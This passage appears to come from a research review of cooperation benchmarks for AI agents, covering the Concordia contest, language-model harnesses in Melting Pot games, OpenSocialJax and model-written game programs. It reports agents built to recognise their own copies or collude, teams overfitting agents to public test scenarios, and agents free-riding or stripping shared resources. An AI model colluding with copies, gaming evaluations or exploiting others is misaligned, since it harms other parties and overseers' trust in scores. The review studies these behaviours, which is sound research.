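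Their model treats success in a scenario as a product of seven factors, one for each demand. If scenario $i$ has demand $j$, the factor is the entry's ability $\theta_j$ to meet it. If the demand is absent, the factor is a base chance $\rho$, which is the same for all absent demands:

$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_{ij}, \qquad \lambda_{ij} = \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if demand } j \text{ is present} \\ \rho & \text{if it is absent} \end{cases}$$

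Here $\Lambda_i$ is the expected score on a scale from 0 to 1, and the abilities and the base chance also lie between 0 and 1. Because the factors multiply, an entry cannot fully make up for a weak ability with a strong one. Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.95 and an ability of 0.5 for the only demand a scenario makes. Its expected score is 0.95⁶ × 0.5, or about 0.37. If the scenario made no demands, the expected score would be 0.95⁷, or about 0.70.

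Tešić and colleagues fitted the model to each entry separately, using 80 percent of its results, and tested the predictions on the rest. The top entries had higher base chances, up to about 0.85, compared with about 0.74 for the lowest. This produces a wider gap in expected scores because the base chance is multiplied in up to seven times. With no demands, the expected scores are 0.32 and 0.12. Estimated abilities did not follow the same order, and some lower-scoring entries had clearly higher estimates for reciprocity and convention following than some of the top entries.

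Putting the published estimates into the formula shows how an entry could win the contest without being good at reciprocity. The table compares the winner with an entry from a lower-ranked team, Team 4:

| | Winner | Team 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Base chance | 0.837 | 0.806 |
| Reciprocity | 0.416 | 0.834 |
| Convention following | 0.570 | 0.698 |
| Expected score, no demands | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Expected score, only convention following demanded | 0.20 | 0.19 |
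| Expected score, only reciprocity demanded | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The winner does better when a scenario demands nothing and worse when it demands reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that did not reward prosocial ability. They suspect the same of some learning agents, because several had similarly high base chances.

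However, the base chances are weak evidence for this. Most demands are absent from most scenarios, so most of the factors are base chances, and almost any entry with a high average score will get a high base chance. The estimates for reciprocity and convention following are more informative because they could have risen with the score but did not.

These estimates also have problems. The labels are only yes or no, and some demands occur in just a handful of scenarios. Teaching and sanctioning occur in the same scenarios, so their effects cannot be separated. Tešić and colleagues also kept only demands that went with lower scores, because they reasoned that a real demand should make a scenario harder. This excludes any cooperative ability that the entrants were good at.

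They discussed the profiles only of entries for which the model had an R² above 0.25, meaning that it explained more than a quarter of the variation in results it had not seen. Even for these entries, up to three quarters of the variation can remain unexplained. The table above uses the published estimates, which cover all entries. The model also did not account for differences between the games. The winner was weak in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so its low reciprocity could partly reflect poor play in that game. The winner's rules are more direct evidence than the model that the winner's score did not depend on cooperating with strangers.

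### The Concordia contest

For NeurIPS 2024, many of the same organizers ran a successor for language-model agents, programs that choose their actions by prompting a large language model. It used Concordia, DeepMind's software for text worlds that work like tabletop role-playing games. The agents write what they want to do, and a game master, also run by a language model, decides what happens. In the five worlds of the contest, the players

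- choose a pub with friends who have different favourites,
- haggle over the price of fruit,
- decide whether to join a strike,
- negotiate an alliance between two villages under threat from raiders, or
- play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma on a reality show, with time to talk before each decision.

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues reported the results in December 2025 in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Each team wrote the code that manages an agent's memory and builds its prompts. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so a team could not win by using a better model.

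The organizers used some of what they had learned in designing the contest. Each team had to submit a single agent for all five worlds, and the agent did not know in advance which setting, character or partners it would get. This made it much harder to write rules for a particular game. The organizers ranked agents by Elo, the chess rating system, which counts wins and losses in pairwise comparisons, so an agent gained little from winning by a huge margin in one world. The top five entries then played against one another and a baseline called the "rational agent", so the finalists faced unfamiliar agents that the organizers had not written.

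The 2023 organizers thought that judging entries by several measures of social welfare would best prevent antisocial behaviour, but Smith and colleagues did not include such measures in their ranking. Agents still earned points for their own outcomes, as assessed by a language model. Smith and colleagues instead tried to design scenarios in which an agent does well if, and only if, it takes opportunities for mutual gain, a stricter condition than in 2023. Most scenarios were meant to satisfy this condition, but some included uncooperative partners, and the tests offered chances to exploit other players' mistakes.

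Two teams again tried to recognize allies. One agent looked for copies of itself and the other for possible colluders. They came 20th and 23rd of 26 (25 entries and the baseline). The agents differed in many other ways, so their rankings do not prove that the tactic had stopped working.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the worst to the best possible result in each scenario. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page, 15 entries beat the best baseline. Many of these leads were small, and Smith and colleagues found that only five entries were clearly better than the rational agent. The average agent's expected score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The organizers had labelled the scenarios before the contest began, so they could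 not have fitted the labels to the results.

The ranking also depended on the partners. The agent Megamind led the first round but came last among the six finalists by Elo, below the baseline. Three other ranking methods put it fourth and the baseline last. The eventual winner, which looked for common ground while taking its own expected profit into account, was fourth by Elo in the first round and first in the final by all four methods.

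Persuasion was the main ability that separated the top agents from the baseline. An agent can use it to reach agreements, but also to talk someone into a bad one, and a score based on the agent's own outcomes cannot distinguish the two unless the scenario rules out the second. Smith and colleagues also note that several teams' agents had scored much higher in the development phase, which suggests that the teams had fitted them to the public scenarios. They add that there were only 14 held-out scenarios and that the model sometimes failed to produce a meaningful answer. The low scores may therefore reflect the limits of a small model from 2024 more than those of language-model agents in general.

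Later work by Emanuel Tewolde, a PhD fellow of the foundation, changes the rules of the game instead of the agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent language models almost always defected in one-off social dilemmas, but that contracts with binding payments raised average payoffs from 7 to 80 percent, on a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 100 is the payoff from full cooperation.

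## Language-model agents in Melting Pot games

DeepMind built Melting Pot for agents that see small colour images and learn by trial and error. Language models work with text, so researchers need software, called a harness, that describes each game state in words and turns the model's replies into moves. The harness's design can determine whether a model earns any reward.

### What the harness changes

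A harness replaces the game's image with a text description. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang et al., 2024) cuts the picture of the map into squares, matches each square against hand-labelled examples, and gives the model a list of the objects in view with their coordinates. *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?* (Mosquera, Pinzón et al., 2024) describes each object in a sentence, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had trouble reading a grid of symbols.

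Both teams also included the rules of the game in their prompts. Mosquera and colleagues told their agents that apples grow faster near other apples and that an empty patch may never recover, facts that an agent trained from pixels has to discover through play.

Many harnesses let the model give commands such as "go to (x, y)" instead of choosing each step and turn. A path-finding program then works out the moves.

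Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, measured how much these commands matter. They first gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the single moves of seven-player Clean Up. It chose the cleaning beam in 95.8 percent of 5,250 decisions and never turned. In one case it faced west and fired into the sand while the dirt lay to the north. They then gave it a menu of commands, such as "eat apple" or "clean dirt" at a given place, which listed only what was possible at that moment. They also trained the model with each kind of control. These are the average numbers of apples the whole team ate per episode:

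| Qwen3-4B | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, single moves | 0 | 0 |
| Untrained, menu | 0 | 76.6 |
| Trained, single moves | 0 | 0 |
| Trained, menu | 93.3 | 95.7 |

In Commons Harvest, the same untrained model collected no apples when it chose single moves and about 77 when it chose from the menu. Its zero was therefore a failure to steer, and is not evidence of whether it would cooperate. In Clean Up, the model needed both the menu and training to score well. The trained results in the table come from a single training run, but Mao and Perrault repeated the training with four small models, five runs each, and every model averaged at least 60 apples in Clean Up.

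They also examined how the agents earned these rewards. In Clean Up, the trained team had three cleaners, three eaters and one agent that hardly moved. In a separate evaluation on Commons Harvest, training raised the harvest by 28 percent but had a much larger effect on the orchard. The untrained team had emptied all six patches by about step 200, while the trained team kept two or three alive until the end at step 400. In a two-player cooking game from outside Melting Pot, a high score came from one agent doing nearly all the work while its partner mostly waited.

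The agents were trained on the team's total reward, so their interests did not conflict. Like CoDreamer's results, these results show that agents can coordinate, but not that an agent would give up its own reward for others.

Scores from a harness are not directly comparable with those of agents trained from pixels. The comparison can favor either one, because the language model has the rules and a path-finder, while the trained agent may have had a billion steps of practice. Results from different harnesses are also hard to compare. Mao and Perrault decline to compare their numbers with those of Mosquera and colleagues because the number of players, the length of the games and the measures all differ.

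### Early agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Mosquera and colleagues put three agents into Commons Harvest with six apple trees. GPT-4 chose the actions and GPT-3.5 did most of the other work, such as planning and reflecting on past events. The researchers gave the agents different personalities and ran ten games for each condition.

Agents with no assigned personality earned the most, followed by selfish agents. Agents told to be cooperative earned the least, whether or not the prompt explained what cooperation meant in this game. Mosquera and colleagues attribute the cooperative agents' low earnings mainly to their reluctance to attack. Attacking, which removes the player who is hit for five steps, is the only direct way to stop someone from over-harvesting. The models seem to have understood cooperation as not attacking, even when attacking could have protected the trees.

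The instruction had little effect on harvesting itself. When the nearest apple was the last one on a tree, agents moved towards it about equally often in every condition. With only one tree on the map, the cooperative agents kept it alive slightly longer, but no group harvested sustainably.

In another test, the researchers told all three agents that one of them, Pedro, was entirely selfish, and told Pedro to act that way. The other two aimed 86 percent of their attacks at him. Each had two possible targets, so random attacks would have hit Pedro about half the time. The agents could clearly use information about an uncooperative player, but because the researchers supplied it, the test does not show that they could have identified Pedro from his behaviour.

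Mosquera and colleagues also paired two agents with two of Melting Pot's over-harvesting bots. The bots earned more on average, but at least one agent beat a bot in half of the games. One sentence in the preprint states that the agents depleted more trees than the bots. This is probably a mistake, since the relevant figure's caption and the discussion both attribute the depletion to the bots.

Cross and colleagues tested their agent, Hypothetical Minds, more systematically. They ran 30 of Melting Pot's scenarios from four substrates, with five episodes each, and the prompts did not reveal the strategies of the background players. The agent uses GPT-4 to write down guesses about another player's strategy, such as "always plays rock". It then predicts the player's next choice from each guess and scores the guess by whether the prediction was right:

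$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

Here $V$ is the value of the guess, which starts at 0, and $r$ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The agent treats a guess as confirmed once its value reaches 0.7. Four correct predictions in a row give 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so the fourth confirms it. If the next prediction is wrong, the value falls to 0.23 and the agent starts considering other guesses again, which lets it respond when a player changes strategy.

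Cross and colleagues compared the agent with three simpler language-model agents and two reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and OPRE. The OPRE results came from *Melting Pot 2.0*. Averaging the published scenario results for each game gives:

| Game | Hypothetical Minds | Best simpler language-model agent | PPO | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running With Scissors, two players | 44.9 | 16.7 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
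| Running With Scissors, eight players | 14.3 | 2.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Collaborative Cooking | 518 | 384 | 110 | 40 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 40.8 | 39.2 | 16.4 | 48.8 |

The agent beats the reinforcement-learning methods in three of the four games. The exception is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where OPRE did better, leading in eight of the ten scenarios. The paper gives the correct count in one place but incorrectly states in another that the agent beats these methods in all four games.

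The agent's largest relative leads are in Running With Scissors, a zero-sum version of rock, paper, scissors, where predicting another player is useful only for beating it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only social dilemma of the four games, the agent barely outscored the best simpler agent. It did well with partners that reciprocate, though. With a tit-for-tat partner, which copies the other player's last choice, it scored 52.5, compared with OPRE's 37.4. With a partner that defects until someone punishes it, the agent defected first and then cooperated, scoring 42.1 compared with 38.7.

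OPRE's lead in the other scenarios may not reflect better social judgement. Cross and colleagues suggest that it collected tokens more efficiently, because GPT-4 often crossed the map for tokens it could have found nearby. Some of the lead also came from playing with a partner that nearly always cooperates, against which defecting scores highest. OPRE earned 102.5 with this partner, and Hypothetical Minds earned 78.7.

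### OpenSocialJax

More recent models can play without path-finding commands. In *OpenSocialJax* (October 2026), Guo, Fang and colleagues, including some of the researchers behind SocialJax, tested eight of them in new versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest. The models chose individual moves, and were given a text map and a note of what each move would do. The researchers also changed the rules from episode to episode, which Melting Pot does not do.

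In OpenCleanup, agents have to make their own cleaning tools. There are four kinds of basic tool, and an agent's last two pick-ups, in order, form one of 16 pairs. Seven pairs work. Five of them each clear light waste of one colour, and the other two turn dark waste into medium and medium into light. The game assigns these seven effects to pairs at random, so the number of possible rule sets is

$$\frac{16!}{9!} = 57{,}657{,}600$$

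In OpenHarvest, apples come in five colours and three stages of ripeness. Hidden rules determine how many points each combination is worth and how fast a new apple grows after someone eats it. There are about 60 million possible rule sets.

The rules and the map stay fixed for five trials of up to 400 steps. The harness records what each agent has learned about the rules from its own experience, and each agent writes itself a short list of lessons between trials. Agents cannot communicate or see one another's scores.

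The prompts do disclose the basic dilemma, stating that cleaning the river helps everyone and that a patch eaten bare produces nothing for the rest of the trial. Ignorance of the rule therefore can't explain why an agent strips a patch. The prompts also state that only the apples an agent eats itself count towards its score, so some of the selfish play may come from agents following their stated objective.

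In the main experiment, each team had five copies of one model, much as in Melting Pot's universalization mode. Each model played three seeds of each game, and each seed had its own map and rules, so small differences between models mean little. Patterns that recur across models are better evidence.

**Cleaning.** Almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first, because its agents already knew some working tools. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in both games, ate its first apple at step 157 in the first trial and at step 47 on average in later ones. But in most teams, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning. Guo and colleagues measure this with the effective number of cleaners:

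$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the waste that the team cleared. If five agents each clear a fifth, the result is 5. If one clears 60 percent and the others 10 percent each, it is 1 / (0.36 + 4 × 0.01) = 2.5, even though all five took part.

This number fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, which was still learning to make the tools. A fall can mean agents are free-riding or dividing the work sensibly, so Guo and colleagues also examined the total amount of cleaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept cleaning at a high level and their returns held steady or rose, which fits a division of labour. GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less in later trials and earned less, which fits free-riding. GLM-5.3-Flash was between these two groups, with slightly less cleaning and lower returns.

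The measure seems to count only waste that an agent turns into water, so an agent that specializes in lightening dark waste would count as a non-cleaner, even though its teammates need that work done first. The falling total and falling returns are better evidence of free-riding than the effective number of cleaners alone.

The agents' notes are consistent with this. In one GPT-6-Luna team, an agent wrote after the second trial that it had eaten 39 apples without firing or entering the river. A teammate had cleared 49 cells in that trial and eaten nothing. Agents see only their own scores, so the first agent had reason to think that staying in the orchard worked. Another note reads, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

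**Harvesting.** Every team ate all the apples in its orchard in every trial. This makes sense just before a trial ends, but most teams did it early and scored close to a simple program that eats apples as soon as it can. Claude Opus 5.5 made the orchard last much longer and earned 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and 8.3 to 9.3 for the others.

Claude's agents had this lead even though both groups knew about the same share of the apples' hidden values by the end, 76 percent for Claude's agents and 78 percent for GPT-6-Sol's. Claude's agents used what they knew more often, eating 72 percent of their apples at the most valuable stage, compared with 52 percent for GPT-6-Sol's.

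Claude's restraint did not last. Its orchards survived longest in the second trial, then for less time in each later trial. From the third trial on, almost all of its agents concluded that holding back was not worthwhile. One wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". The rivals were copies of the same model, so restraint would have worked if all of them had kept to it, but they had no way to agree on this. In the Concordia contest, by contrast, Smith and colleagues tested agents that could negotiate in words, so the OpenSocialJax results may understate what these models could achieve if they could communicate.

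Guo and colleagues also tested a team of five different models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol, and the open models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-5.3-Flash. In OpenCleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped cleaning. The mixed team ate more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team, but Claude earned far less than it did in that team. In OpenHarvest, the mixed team emptied the orchard as fast as the weaker models' single-model teams did. Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow, and its return fell to about the same level as the other models'.

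One cooperator could sustain the river because clean water lets apples grow for everyone, and the other players cannot undo the cleaning by eating. But in the orchard, any of the other four players can eat an apple that one player leaves. The zapping beam helped little because it removes a player for only 12 steps. Claude's agent noted that it had zapped the worst offender once or twice without stopping that player.

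The incentives also differ between OpenHarvest and OpenCleanup. Guo and colleagues told some copies of GPT-6-Luna to care about the group and others to care only about their own score, and varied the mix. In OpenHarvest, the selfish agents earned more than the group-minded ones in every mix. In OpenCleanup, a lone group-minded agent among selfish ones earned more than the agents in a fully selfish team, because apples grow only if someone cleans.

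This makes it harder to call Claude's cleaning a sacrifice. Guo and colleagues conclude that Claude sustained the river at its own expense by comparing its earnings with what it earned in a team of copies. A better comparison, which they did not test, would be with its earnings in the same mixed team if it had stopped cleaning. If nobody else had taken over, cleaning may have been the best choice even for a selfish agent.

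### Programs written by language models

A language model can also write a program that plays the game, much as the winners of the 2023 contest wrote rules by hand. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had models write a Python program for a ten-player version of Clean Up in which players lose a point for cleaning. The program has access to the whole map and controls all ten players. Each model revised its program three times, using feedback from a test each time.

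Some runs gave only the average reward as feedback. Others added measures of total reward, equality, how long resources lasted and how often players were out of the game. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the richer feedback raised the group's reward per step from 1.79 to 2.75, and equality from 0.13 to 0.54, where 1 means all players earn the same. There were only three runs of each kind, and their results overlapped. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the group's reward rose less, from 1.14 to 1.37.

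Gallego explains the gain by noting that a low reward can mean either too few cleaners or too many. If there are too few, the apples run out early, and if there are too many, the cleaners bear the burden while the others collect the apples, so equality is low. The extra measures show which mistake has occurred. When given these measures, the model wrote programs that adjusted the number of cleaners to the pollution, whereas with reward alone it wrote programs with fixed cleaning roles.

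None of this requires self-interested players to cooperate. Gallego's follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), acknowledges that using one program for all players turns the dilemma into a scheduling problem. The follow-up used a coding agent to redesign the prompts, feedback and tools given to the model that wrote the program. The coding agent added a fairness mechanism, usually a rota for cleaning, in every run where the goal was to raise the return of the worst-off player, and in none where the goal was total reward. With Gemini, the programs written to help the worst-off player raised that player's return from below −80 to 290, and the group's total reward was only 1 percent lower than when total reward was the goal.
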